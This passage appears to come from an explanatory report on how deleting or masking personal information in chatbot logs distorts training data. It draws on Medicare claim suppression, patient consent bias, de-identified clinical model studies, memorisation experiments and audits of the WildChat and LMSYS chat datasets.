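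The deletions removed data on much more than addiction because CMS removed the whole claim. If a man spends a week in hospital with cirrhosis, hepatitis C, depression and alcohol dependence, a researcher loses all four diagnoses, even though the privacy rule concerns only the alcohol dependence.

Kathryn Rough and colleagues measured the loss in data from Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. As MDedge's *Privacy measure inadvertently suppresses substance abuse data* reports, they compared complete files for 2000 to 2006 with files for 2007 to 2010 that lacked the addiction claims. (CMS started withholding claims in 2013, but the files it then supplied for some earlier years had gaps as well.) The study covered 63 million inpatient claims and 13.6 billion outpatient claims. Rough and colleagues chose six conditions that often accompany substance abuse and four that do not:

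| Condition | Change in inpatient diagnosis rate |
|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | −57% |
| Tobacco use | −51% |
| Cirrhosis | −49% |
| Depression | −38% |
| Anxiety | −27% |
| HIV | −24% |
| Type 2 diabetes, stroke, hypertension, kidney disease | No appreciable change |

The last row makes the result convincing, because if Medicaid patients had become healthier in 2007, or hospitals had changed how they recorded diagnoses, the rates for diabetes and stroke would probably have moved too. Bagley's *If you care about research, you should care about federal data suppression* gives raw figures of 2,076 HIV diagnoses per 100,000 beneficiaries in 2006 and 1,254 in 2007. That 40% fall is larger than the study's estimate of 24%, presumably because the estimate allows for existing trends.

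Bagley and Frakt, who campaigned to have the claims restored, put the share that CMS withheld at about 8% of inpatient Medicaid claims and 4.5% of inpatient Medicare claims. Later data raised the Medicare figure to 6.8% for 2014. Withholding around 8% of all inpatient claims could remove more than half of the hepatitis C diagnoses. The overall deletion rate is a poor guide to how much of a condition disappears, because that depends on how often the condition shares a claim with a substance abuse code. For a chat log, the corresponding number is the proportion of conversations on a topic that also contain personal information. A filter that deletes only 8% of conversations could still remove most of those in which someone asks for help with a court filing.

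In outpatient data, the rates for the same six conditions fell much less, and only the 6.3% fall in anxiety diagnoses was statistically significant. Fewer outpatient claims had been deleted. The Incidental Economist's *How much Medicare data are being withheld anyway?* gives counts from an anonymous analyst who searched complete Medicare files for the codes that triggered deletion. The codes appeared on about 5% of inpatient claims, 1% of claims from outpatient facilities and 0.5% of claims from physicians.

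This is probably because a hospital claim covers a whole stay and lists many diagnoses together, whereas an outpatient claim may cover a single appointment. If the man with cirrhosis visits a liver clinic in March and an addiction clinic in April, deleting the April claim leaves the March claim, which still records his hepatitis C.

Conversations with an assistant vary in the same way. Someone might ask about multiple sclerosis on Monday, about guardianship on Thursday, and on Friday for a letter to their brother, giving his name. A filter that deletes Friday's conversation leaves the other two intact. Dana put all three into one prompt, so deletion would remove everything. If the developer deleted single messages instead of whole conversations, less would be lost, but a reply that depends on a deleted message would make little sense.

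### The gaps in Medicare data

In a 2018 study, Austin and colleagues re-created the deletions on Medicare data, which mainly cover people aged 65 and over. The deletions made hepatitis C appear 11.7% less common than it was, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Substance Abuse Data Redacted for 4 Years Fueling Flawed Research*. They affected at least one claim for 7.1% of the 6.3 million beneficiaries and removed nearly $7 billion of inpatient spending, around 5% of the total.

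The underestimate was 11.7% in Medicare, far smaller than the 57% in Medicaid. The two programmes insure different people, and the Medicare gap was wider among beneficiaries under 65. The Medicare count may also have included diagnoses from outpatient claims, most of which were not deleted. The same deletion rule can evidently have very different effects depending on whose records it is applied to, so one company's deletion rates for medical prompts would be a poor guide to another's.

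Roberto, Brandt and colleagues (2017) found another way to detect the missing claims. CMS had deleted claims from the 2012 files but still supplied each person's true total spending. The researchers added up the remaining claims for each person with serious mental illness and compared the sum with that total. The two differed for 19.7% of the group. Among those with missing claims, the files understated spending under Medicare Part A, which mainly covers hospital care, by 57%. These people also differed significantly from the rest of the group, so researchers could not treat the loss as random.

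Developers could use the same method by keeping counts of conversations by topic and length after discarding the conversations themselves. Later researchers could use these counts, which need not identify anyone, to see which kinds of conversation the filtered data underrepresent.

Without such a record, people may not notice the gap. None of the senior researchers who spoke to The Incidental Economist had known about the deletions when they received their files. Rough and colleagues pointed out that a hospital that often admits people with addictions would appear to perform better than it did, because many return visits were missing from the data and its readmissions would seem low. An assistant could also appear better than it is if its developer drew both the training prompts and the test prompts from one filtered log. The hard requests missing from training would also be missing from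 the test, so the score would not fall.

CMS had a less destructive option in principle. The Congressional Research Service describes software that divides a medical record into categories and removes only the protected parts, much as masking does to a prompt. SAMHSA's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* (2017) clarified that the ban on sharing information further covered only what would identify someone as having had a substance use disorder, and that other health information could be shared if the law otherwise allowed it. But some networks that hospitals use to exchange records leave out addiction treatment data altogether because separating it is so difficult and expensive. A developer with hundreds of millions of prompts has the same incentive to delete whole conversations, since it can do without them.

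The United States eventually reversed the policy and instead controlled who could use the data. SAMHSA's rule of January 2017 let anyone who lawfully held the records, including insurers, disclose them to researchers who met existing standards for protecting human subjects. Notice & Comment's *Restoring access to federal health-care data* explains that in practice this meant approval from an ethics board and agreed safeguards. CMS stopped the deletions in mid-2017 and began restoring the missing claims, according to Chief Healthcare Executive. Daries and colleagues had proposed a similar approach for student data, in which researchers could see identifiable records but would be held to ethical and legal rules.

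This solution would not transfer easily to AI training, because a model that has memorised a medical file may reproduce it for members of the public who, unlike researchers, never agreed to keep it confidential. Access controls can protect prompts from a company's staff, but they don't limit what the trained model might reveal.

### Patients who refuse consent differ from those who agree

Medical records can also be missing from research because patients did not agree to share them. Here the patient decides, rather than a rule or software, and patients who agree tend to differ in other ways from those who do not.

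*REPRESENT* covered more than 40,000 patients admitted to hospital in Switzerland over one year. It used information on all of them to compare the 36% who consented to the use of their data with the 64% who did not. Those who consented were older and better off, and more of them were Swiss nationals who spoke the dominant local language. They were more likely to have cancer or chronic heart disease and less likely to have dementia or a drug problem. Research based only on the consenting patients would therefore under-represent people with drug problems, as the Medicare files did, although no records had been deleted from the Swiss data.

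Consent rates vary widely with the setting. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review of 15 studies, found that on average 84% of patients agreed when researchers had to ask for permission first. In the one study that included everyone except those who objected, 97% stayed in. *Ethical issues in implementation research* gives lower figures for family doctors' patients who had to give active consent: 67% in the United States and 61% in Britain. In the American study, 25% refused and 8% did not reply. Most of the missing British patients had expressed no objection, since 32% did not reply and only 7% refused.

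The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In Switzerland, patients who agreed had more illnesses than those who did not. But *Ethical issues in implementation research* also describes a trial that randomly assigned people with angina to receive an opt-in or opt-out invitation to a clinic. Of those who had to opt in, 38% attended, compared with 50% of those who could opt out. The opt-out attendees were in poorer health, so the extra step of opting in had apparently put off some of the sickest people.

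Events can change whose records are missing from research, as *NHS national data opt-outs* found in England. In 2021 the government planned a central database of general practice records, and more than 1.3 million people opted out in the month before a deadline. The share of the population opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97%. Among people in their forties it rose from 2.89% to 6.04%, and it rose more among women than men. According to the study, the opt-outs were likely to shrink samples and unpredictably distort research on how common illnesses are.

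Chat logs have the same kind of gap wherever users can refuse to let a company train on their conversations. Someone about to describe an affair or a criminal charge has more reason to refuse than someone asking for a recipe. If such users do opt out more often, sensitive requests are already underrepresented before the privacy filter runs, and comparing prompts before and after filtering would not measure that part of the loss. The medical studies can't be used to estimate its size, because their results conflict even on whether sicker people are more likely to take part.

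### Differences between research records and chat logs

In both the edX and insurance cases, details in a record led to the loss of the whole record. A developer that deletes prompts containing personal information would likewise lose everything else in those prompts. The parallel is weaker in several other respects.

CMS deleted all addiction claims because of their topic, which also removed hepatitis C claims that occurred together with addiction. A privacy filter doesn't target any topic, so medical and legal requests are lost the way hepatitis C claims were, only when they occur together with whatever triggers deletion. The insurance data show that such losses can be very large, but chat logs are needed to measure how often legal questions include names.

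k-anonymity also works differently from a privacy filter. It deletes a record because few others resemble it, so small groups lose more. A filter that looks for names treats a prompt the same way whether ten people or ten million have asked something similar. A rare disease would therefore not lose more prompts just for being rare, although it might if people with rare diseases write longer and more personal accounts.

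Insurance claims use standard codes, which a program can find without error. Personal information in ordinary prose has no such codes, so a chat filter also loses data to false alarms, which didn't happen with the insurance data. But free text gives developers a better alternative to deletion, which is to mask the personal details. A masked prompt keeps most of its meaning because people explain their circumstances in sentences. In the edX records, a student's forum activity was a single number, and replacing it with a range discarded much of its information.

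The most important difference is how people use the data. A researcher who counts hepatitis C diagnoses in incomplete files will undercount them in direct proportion to the missing claims. Removing 57% of the relevant prompts does not make an assistant's answers about hepatitis C 57% worse, because the model has read about the disease in its general training and may need few examples of how to discuss it. But a researcher who learns the size of the gap can correct the count with simple arithmetic. Knowing how many prompts the developer deleted does not make up for a model's lack of practice in replying to a frightened person who names the relatives involved.

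## Experiments on text with personal details removed

Altering the personal details in prompts can remove information the model needs, even when a developer keeps every prompt. Researchers have looked for this loss in two ways. Some train a model on altered text and then test it. Others remove details from the prompts they give to an already trained model and check whether its answers get worse.

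Only the experiments that train a model on redacted text measure how redaction affects learning. Redacting the prompts given to a finished model shows how often its answers depend on a personal detail, but that model has already learned how to use details such as an age or a deadline. If it can answer without them, that doesn't show it could have learned to do so from redacted text.

### Details that carry the answer

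Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish three-year-old, and the reply in the training data gives the right dose for that age. If the developer masks the age in the prompt but leaves the reply unchanged, training makes the model more likely to give that dose when the prompt has [AGE] in place of the child's age. The model learns to give a dose without knowing the age, which is worse than not training on the example at all.

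The effect of masking depends on whether the reply was written before or after the details were removed. If a parent asks about a dose and the child's age is masked, someone replying to the masked prompt would probably ask for the age or list doses for several ages. A model can safely learn to do this, although it might then ask parents for an age they have already given. In reinforcement learning, the model always replies to the masked prompt, so it doesn't learn to guess the missing details unless the scoring system rewards confident guesses.

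Dates matter in law because a person must sue within a set time, called the limitation period. A woman who was injured on 10 March 2023 in a place with a two-year period, and who asks for advice in June 2025, is probably too late. If the injury date is replaced with [DATE], nobody can tell. Generalising it to "2023" doesn't help either, since an injury in September 2023 would leave her three months to sue. Surrogate dates work if the software moves every date in the conversation by the same number of days, which preserves the time between the injury and the question.

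In a family dispute, the actual names may not matter, but readers need them to tell the people apart. "Ruth's mother Ann won't let Joan see Ruth's son" becomes "[NAME]'s mother [NAME] won't let [NAME] see [NAME]'s son", and it's no longer clear whose son Joan wants to see. Numbered labels fix this. In "[NAME 1]'s mother [NAME 2] won't let [NAME 3] see [NAME 1]'s son", the boy is still the grandson of the woman who won't let Joan see him.

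### Training on Swedish hospital records

Researchers at Stockholm University have run some of the most thorough training experiments, using patient records from the Karolinska University Hospital and BERT, an older type of language model that classifies and labels text but doesn't write replies. In *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data* (2022), Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues trained one model on records in which substitutes replaced the detected personal details, and another on records without the sentences that contained those details. On six tasks, neither did worse than a model trained on the unaltered records.

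That experiment altered only the general training text. Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024), in *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, also put surrogates into the smaller labelled datasets used to train a model for a particular task. They trained each of 30 combinations of models and data ten times, across five clinical tasks. Using surrogates at both stages preserved performance.

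The effect is small partly because personal details and medical terms seldom overlap. In a study reviewed in the 2024 article, Berg and colleagues found that de-identification affected only about 1% of the clinical terms in Swedish records. In most of the errors, the software confused names of people and hospital units with drugs, body parts and disorders. Diseases named after doctors, such as Alzheimer's, are easy to mistake for personal names, though newer detectors make this mistake less often. In the worst case, the software takes a word like "fracture" for a personal detail and replaces it with something irrelevant.

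The results were much worse when the task involved personal details. According to the same review, Yeniterzi and colleagues trained detectors of personal information on records with surrogates and tested them on unaltered records. These detectors had an F1 score of 0.728, compared with 0.862 for detectors trained on the originals. In a similar experiment in Swedish by Berg and colleagues, recall fell from 85% to 50%. Most of the misses were places, health care units and full dates. Software that picks surrogates from a list probably produces neater names and dates than busy doctors type.

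Replacing personal details with markers can also create a mismatch between training and test text. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019) describes a model trained on hospital notes altered in this way. It did not outperform general models in two tests of finding personal details, where the notes contained realistic names, though it did in other clinical tasks. The researchers suspected that the markers were to blame and suggested replacing them with invented details before training.

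These models are tiny by current standards, with little more than 100 million parameters, and none of them had to give advice. Still, the losses follow the same pattern as in Furukawa and Oprea's experiment, where masking mainly harmed replies that needed personal details. If that pattern holds for assistants, masking would harm explanations of a disease or a law less than letters, forms and messages, where a good reply has to handle names and dates correctly.

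### Surrogates usually do less harm than labels or deletion

Berg and colleagues also compared four ways of treating personal details in the same labelled data: replacing them with surrogates, replacing them with a uniform mask, replacing them with a label giving the type of detail, and deleting the whole sentence. They trained models to find clinical terms in three sets of records. Surrogates reduced performance the least, and deleting sentences reduced it the most. Vakili and colleagues report a similar ranking outside medicine from Lothritz and colleagues, who tested several treatments on eight general language tasks with two kinds of model. All the treatments reduced performance slightly, and surrogates reduced it the least.

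Deleting sentences hurt Berg's models but not the one that Vakili and colleagues trained in 2022, probably because of the amount of text. The hospital corpus for general training contained about 2.8 billion words, so the model could learn the same vocabulary and grammar from other sentences. A labelled dataset is much smaller, and deleting a sentence also removes its labelled examples. User prompts enter an assistant's training at the later stage, which uses fewer and more specific examples, so Berg's result is the better guide to the effect of deleting them.

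The ranking also comes from tasks in which a surrogate can't make the answer wrong. Changing a patient's city from Uppsala to Malmö, for example, doesn't change which words in a sentence are drug names. But the answer to a legal question like Dana's depends on the state, so a label may be safer than a surrogate state, which could teach the model the wrong law.

### Korean text and business calls

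Park, Han and colleagues (2021), in *KLUE*, a set of Korean language tests, trained the same model twice from scratch, once on original text and once on text with surrogates. They replaced 16 kinds of detail that follow a fixed pattern, such as phone numbers, email addresses and bank accounts, and left people's names alone. Across all the text they had collected for training, this changed 1.2% of the material. These are some of the scores:

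| Task | Original text | Text with surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting headlines by topic | 83.40 | 83.39 |
| Finding names, places and dates | 84.84 | 84.99 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | 62.13 | 62.88 |
| Tracking what a user wants during a conversation | 47.14 | 46.21 |
| Identifying how two people or things are related | 65.25 | 62.79 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 81.60 | 78.50 |

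Park and colleagues called the drop "quite minimal", which is fair for most rows, but the 3.1 percentage point drop in the last row means about 93 more wrong answers on a test of 3,000 questions. It's hard to see why random phone numbers would make a model worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The comparison gives only one score for each version of the text, so the gap could come from chance differences between two training runs. If the gap is real, a developer who only checked whether the model still recognised topics would have missed it.

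Business calls are closer to what an assistant handles. In *Data Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Fine-Tuning on Call Transcripts*, Zhang, Paling and colleagues (2024) describe how the phone company Dialpad fine-tuned Llama 2, an openly available chat model with 7 billion parameters, on 13,000 masked conversations and 59,000 examples from other sources. They numbered the labels within each call, so that a caller named Pam remained [PERSON_NAME_1] throughout. They also switched off the detection of dates and times because it raised too many false alarms. Leaving dates and times unmasked would also be a good choice for text about legal deadlines.

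The fine-tuned model wrote summaries and lists of follow-up actions, and classified the purpose and outcome of calls. It scored higher than GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 on all four tasks. Its summaries scored 0.61 for overlap with reference texts, compared with 0.58 for the next-best model.

A model can evidently learn useful things from masked conversations. It's unclear how much the masking hurt performance, because Dialpad didn't train a model on the raw transcripts for comparison, and the competing models had no special training on its calls. The test transcripts were also masked, so the model never had to handle a real name. Zhang and colleagues add that, in practice, having the names of users or companies helped with some tasks.

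### Removing some people's details can expose others'

Removing personal details also affects what the model memorises about the people whose details remain. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses into encyclopedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned a language model on that text. They then had the model continue 25,000 snippets of web text and collected every address from the training data that appeared in its output.

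Next, Borkar and colleagues deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the same 25,000 prompts. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. New addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also caused new ones to appear. To rule out chance, they retrained five models on the full data, and these produced fewer distinct addresses than the models retrained after a deletion.

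The newly exposed addresses were already close to being memorised by the first model, which predicted them more easily than the addresses that were never exposed. They were exposed once the most easily memorised addresses had been removed.

Developers still have reason to remove personal details, because removing most people's details lowers the total exposure. In another experiment, a model trained on the full set of addresses revealed 283 of them, and a model trained on half the set revealed 57. Adding addresses also increased the risk to the existing ones, in some cases by a factor of more than seven. However, removing most people's details doesn't guarantee that each remaining person is safer than before.

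Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that became extractable only after the model had trained on further text. When they removed passages with overlapping names from that text and repeated the training, only 10 of the addresses became extractable. These results might lead developers to filter more aggressively, which would remove more medical, legal and interpersonal material.

### How much a finished model can do without

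Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, looked for the least personal information a prompt can contain and still get a good answer. Each detail can be kept, generalised or replaced with a label. Dana's prompt has eight details if we count her name, age, address, the month of her diagnosis, the diagnosis, Kevin's name, the deadline and the case number, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible versions.

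The search first tests each detail separately. If masking and generalising the deadline each spoil the answer, the deadline stays in every later version. If the diagnosis must stay too, the six remaining details give 3⁶ = 729 versions. The search begins with the most heavily redacted version and restores information one step at a time, turning a label into a general description or a general description into the original. A small language model, trained to predict which of two versions reveals less, determines the order. The search selects the first version that gets an acceptable answer.

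For real chats, the new answer was "acceptable" if GPT-4o judged that it covered all the key points of the user's message, using the answer to the original prompt as a reference. Before this check, the software replaced any labels in the new answer with the real details. For multiple-choice questions from medical exams and legal cases, the model had to choose the right option five times out of five.

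Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on 315 chat messages and 218 exam questions. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Chat: masked | Chat: generalised | Chat: kept | Exams: masked | Exams: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% | 56.2% |

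Larger models generally tolerated more redaction. They may be better at inferring what is missing, or they may simply give more stable answers. A model as small as Qwen2.5-0.5B can change its answer after any edit to the prompt, and the search would then record that the edited detail was necessary.

GPT-5 still answered the medical exam questions correctly with all 113 ages and 709 of the 743 health details masked. This result may overstate how well models can answer without such details, and it doesn't suggest that patients could leave out their symptoms. The answer options give some help, and the test used only questions that all nine models, including the smallest, had already answered correctly five times. The models may also have seen the questions during training, which Zhou and colleagues say future work should take into account.

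The chat results are more believable, but they make redaction look less harmful than it is. The judge checked whether an answer covered the key points, which a general answer can do without suiting the person who asked. The personal details were also restored before judging, so a letter addressed to [NAME 1] had the real name back by the time it was scored. A company that masks prompts for training doesn't restore the details, so the model learns from the masked text.

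Models were poor at predicting which details they needed. When asked to choose in advance, most tended to generalise details that could have been masked. On the legal questions, GPT-4.1 chose to generalise 95% of the details and mask none, although the search had found that it could still answer with 401 of the 402 masked. This tendency weakens privacy but may be useful for training data, because a developer who let a language model decide what to mask would tend to keep more of the context.

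### Which details people judged relevant

In *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (Serenari and Lee, 2025), three graduate students labelled each name, place or similar detail in 866 real ChatGPT prompts as relevant or irrelevant. A detail was relevant if replacing it would change the meaning of the prompt or make the response much worse. To decide, the students could compare a model's responses before and after a random replacement. They agreed about 75% of the time, and the majority label was used for the rest.

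| Type of detail | Relevant | Irrelevant | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 228 | 363 | 39% |
| Organisation | 160 | 54 | 75% |
| City or country | 267 | 23 | 92% |
| Landmark | 26 | 4 | 87% |
| Demographic group | 62 | 2 | 97% |
| Facility | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| All | 748 | 447 | 63% |

The students thought 63% of the details mattered, while GPT-5 needed fewer than 6% left intact. Part of the gap comes from how the details were replaced. A model can often work around a detail replaced with a label, but a random substitute misleads it. In Serenari and Lee's example, a question about the population of Chicago gets a useless answer if the software changes the city to Los Angeles.

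That example also shows that many of the relevant details weren't private. Asking about Chicago's population identifies nobody, so a precise filter would leave the question unchanged. The damage comes from filters that treat every place name as personal. Serenari and Lee used Presidio to replace details in the prompts with labels, and restored the details afterwards. A judging model gave the responses an average of 7.29, compared with 9.32 for responses to unaltered prompts. The average was 9.19 with a tool they had trained to replace only irrelevant details, using plausible substitutes.

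The two studies found the same order of importance among types of personal detail. In one of Zhou and colleagues' two chat collections, GPT-5 could do without 94% of people's names but only 69% of places. A developer could therefore mask names more freely than places, as long as the labels distinguish different people. Little in either study applies to requests like Dana's. Serenari and Lee didn't label ages, dates or diagnoses, and they used only the first message of each conversation. People often introduce everyone in the first message and refer back to them later, so a name that seems irrelevant at first may become important.

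### What courts withhold

Courts have long had to publish the facts of a dispute without exposing everyone involved. Peter Henderson, Mark Krass and colleagues at Stanford built Pile of Law, a dataset of court opinions, statutes and other legal documents, partly to see whether AI developers could use the courts' rules for doing this. Stanford HAI's *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models* (2022) describes their findings.

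No US jurisdiction reveals Social Security numbers, financial account numbers, dates of birth or the names of minors. Other rules depend on the case. Courts normally publish the names of people in civil lawsuits, but they often use pseudonyms for victims of sexual assault. Judges can also protect people who apply for asylum or disability benefits.

These rules remove little that a legal argument needs. A judgment can leave out a child's name and a date of birth and still explain who the child's mother is and when an injury happened. A filter that flags any date close to a person's name treats dates of birth and dates of injury the same way.

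The researchers also tested whether a model could learn privacy rules that vary by case. They trained one on Pile of Law to predict whether a paragraph in an immigration case should use a pseudonym, and it was right 80% of the time. It was more likely to choose a pseudonym for sentences about asylum and torture than for sentences about criminal offences, which is consistent with the law. That accuracy is too low for a filter used alone, but the test suggests that software can consider why a detail should be private as well as what form it takes.

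However, developers couldn't just copy the courts. Courts weigh privacy against the public's interest in open justice, and people who type a problem into a chatbot haven't agreed to that trade-off. Under the usual rule for civil cases, Kevin's name would stay in Dana's prompt. Court practice also varies by subject, so the legal text developers receive is missing real names more often in asylum claims than in criminal cases. A model trained on that text gets less practice with named people in some kinds of case than in others, even if nobody has deleted any documents.

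## Which real chatbot requests contain personal information

Deleting prompts that contain personal information reduces the share of medical, legal and interpersonal requests only if people put identifying details in them more often than in other requests, such as questions about spreadsheets. AI companies could check this in their own logs, but they seldom publish those logs. Outsiders mostly rely on two public collections of about a million conversations each, which their creators filtered before release.

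### Two collections, two kinds of cleaning

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a public web page where anyone could use ChatGPT models for free if they let the researchers publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected 1.04 million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. They used Presidio, the name recogniser spaCy and their own rules to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses. This cleaning didn't remove whole conversations, so it didn't change the mix of topics.

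For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran a free website where people could chat with 25 different models. They collected a million conversations between April and August 2023 and tried to remove every conversation that contained personal information. If people who wanted help with a court filing gave their names more often than people who wanted Python code, the dataset contains too few requests for help with court filings, and no one can tell from the published conversations how many are missing.

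The average user message is about 70 tokens long in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 296 in WildChat. Deleting prompts that contain personal information would lower LMSYS-Chat-1M's average, since it tends to remove long prompts first. But the two sites attracted different people, and some very long prompts raise WildChat's average, so the filter may have contributed little to the difference.

Counts from both datasets understate how often people identify themselves or others. A count of names in WildChat misses those that Presidio already removed, and a count in LMSYS-Chat-1M misses the removed conversations, which contained the most names. WildChat is more useful here because it keeps a conversation after removing a phone number from it, so the conversation can still be counted under a topic such as healthcare.

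### Relationship requests name people more often than medical ones

In the most detailed audit, *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, taking only one from each internet address so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate. They ran Microsoft's Azure detector, which recognises more than 20 kinds of personal detail, and had GPT-4 label each conversation by task, such as translation, and by sensitive topic, such as healthcare. They checked each label by reading 20 conversations and dropped any that was right less than 70% of the time. On average, the remaining task labels were right 89% of the time and the topic labels 87%.

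The detector flagged at least one item in more than 70% of the conversations, even after Presidio had processed them. Mireshghallah and colleagues highlight that personal information appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, two tasks where people might not expect it. Those figures match the rates for people's names alone. The detector also flagged an organisation in 46% of translation requests and a web address in 30% of code-editing requests.

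The rates by topic bear most directly on what a filter would remove:

| Topic | Share of sample | Contains a person's name | Contains an organisation's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 4.1% | 28% | 28% |
| Personal relationships | 3.3% | 72% | 44% |
| Emotions and mental health | 2.0% | 68% | 38% |
| Job, visa and other applications | 4.2% | 41% | 63% |
| Financial and corporate | 7.2% | 38% | 72% |
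| Academic and education | 29.9% | 45% | 41% |
| Quoted code | 19.5% | 19% | 32% |
| Fandom | 14.0% | 88% | 54% |
| Sexual and erotic | 6.3% | 82% | 40% |

People's names appear in 28% of healthcare conversations, which is less often than in homework or job applications. Only quoted code has a lower rate in the table. Conversations about relationships have one of the highest rates, at 72%. The sample contains only about 205 healthcare conversations and 165 about relationships, so chance could move either rate by six or seven percentage points, but that is much smaller than the 44-point gap between them.

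If a developer deleted every conversation in which this detector found a person's name, about 148 of the 205 healthcare conversations would remain, along with 46 of the 165 about relationships and 32 of the 100 about emotions and mental health. The ratio of healthcare to relationship conversations in the sample would rise from roughly 5:4 to more than 3:1.

Mental health requests therefore resemble relationship requests more than other medical requests in the personal information they contain. This may be because people who feel lonely or anxious tend to explain who is involved, while people can ask about a drug without mentioning anyone.

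The tasks show a similar split. The detector found a person's name in 63% of conversations where people asked for personal advice, on subjects such as mental health and relationships, compared with 46% of requests to write an email or message and 27% of conversations where people asked for explanations or practical advice. People can ask for a message template and fill in the names themselves. One of the published examples asks for an email to chase up a reply without saying whose.

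Much of the sensitive material contained nothing that a detector is designed to flag. Almost 15% of the conversations touched on subjects such as sexual preferences or drug use. In one, the user asks how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for a very small dose, and the detector flagged nothing. Mireshghallah and colleagues treat this as a weakness of detectors. It is a weakness for privacy, but it helps training because the filter leaves the dosage question intact.

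They also write that detectors flag at best a minority of conversations on some sensitive topics, such as fandom. This seems inconsistent with their own finding of names in 88% of fandom conversations, though they may mean that the names aren't the sensitive part.

### Invented people and well-known companies

Many of the names in WildChat belong to fictional characters. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 of its English conversations and found that over a third involved fiction, including original stories, role-play, fan fiction and erotica. One user returned more than 30 times to a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor from Los Angeles, and Andrew Bennett, a journalist from Brooklyn, who travel back to the 1990s. A detector that looks for names and places would flag nearly every sentence of this story without protecting anyone's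 privacy.

In the *Trust No Bot* sample, 89% of requests for stories or scripts contained a person's name. If that rate holds and a third of all conversations are fiction, a filter that deleted every conversation containing a name would remove about 30% of WildChat in fiction alone. This estimate is rough because Gupta and colleagues counted every conversation, while *Trust No Bot* took one per address, which gives less weight to people who write many stories. Mireshghallah and colleagues add that it would be very difficult to tell whether a user has put real people into a story.

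Organisation names also inflate the counts. The detector found one in 73% of requests for comparisons and recommendations, such as questions about which brand of monitor to buy. A company's name rarely identifies a private person, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter has no label for organisations. Dates and quantities also count towards the more than 70% of conversations in which the detector flagged something. A developer using a filter this broad would delete most of its log for reasons that have little to do with privacy.

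Fiction also affects what happens to every other topic. It raises the overall deletion rate, which makes other topics look safer than they would be in a log with fewer named characters. Take the rates for names in the table and two invented overall rates:

| | Overall deletion rate of 50% | Overall deletion rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare (28% deleted) | Share grows by 44% | Share shrinks by 10% |
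| Personal relationships (72% deleted) | Share shrinks by 44% | Share shrinks by 65% |

The same filter could thus raise the share of medical requests in a log dominated by fiction and slightly lower it in a log of ordinary questions. The share of relationship requests falls in both.

### WildChat's users are unusual

A company's log probably resembles the second column more than the first. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Creative writing made up 3.5% of conversations among the least active Copilot users and 21.6% among the least active WildChat users. For programming, the figures were 5.1% and 14.5%. Travel and shopping were more common on Copilot.

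Hicke and Tomlinson also sorted conversations by what the user was trying to do. Looking up a simple fact accounted for 62% of Copilot conversations at the start of the six-month study and 49% at the end. In WildChat, that share fell from 32% to 17%, while requests to generate text rose from 23% to 55%. They conclude that WildChat overrepresents skilled, frequent users and that people should be careful about treating it as typical. Some of its later conversations are identical templates submitted in bulk for translation and similar jobs.

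People who look up simple facts have little reason to name anyone, so Copilot's overall deletion rate would probably be lower than WildChat's. But Copilot is only one product, and in 2024 it was closely tied to a search engine. Assistants that people use for long conversations may have deletion rates between the two.

The way the conversations were collected may also have changed what people typed. WildChat's users had agreed to publication, which gave them a reason to leave out details such as a sister's name. But the site required no account, and Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some people used it to hide activities that could have got them banned from ChatGPT. Zheng and colleagues say that most of the users in LMSYS-Chat-1M were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out the latest models, and coding and software dominated their questions. People testing a model may well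 ask about subjects, such as divorce law, that have no bearing on their own lives.

### What detectors mistake for personal information

Detectors make different mistakes in different kinds of text, and this too changes the mix. The Azure detector reported international bank account numbers in the WildChat sample, but when Mireshghallah and colleagues read those cases, none was a bank account number. Most were access tokens for software services. The detector also took fragments of code for web addresses, and sometimes for organisations. They discarded several categories altogether, including passport numbers, because the error rate was so high. (One of the supposed passport numbers was genuine.)

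These false alarms mainly affect programmers. A filter that deletes every flagged conversation removes too many coding requests, which slightly raises every other topic's share. Presidio has the opposite effect when it mistakes doses for dates of birth, because the filter then removes too many medical requests. The topics a filter wrongly reduces therefore depend on the detector, and a developer can't assume that the errors cancel out.

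Zhao and colleagues list ten languages that their cleaning of WildChat covered: English, Chinese, Russian, French, Spanish, German, Portuguese, Italian, Japanese and Korean. They found 68 languages with more than 100 prompts each. Languages outside the list account for less than 15% of the messages, but they are most of the languages in the data. If a filter deletes conversations that contain personal information but doesn't work in Hausa, Hausa conversations become a larger share of the remaining data, and the model trains on the names in them.

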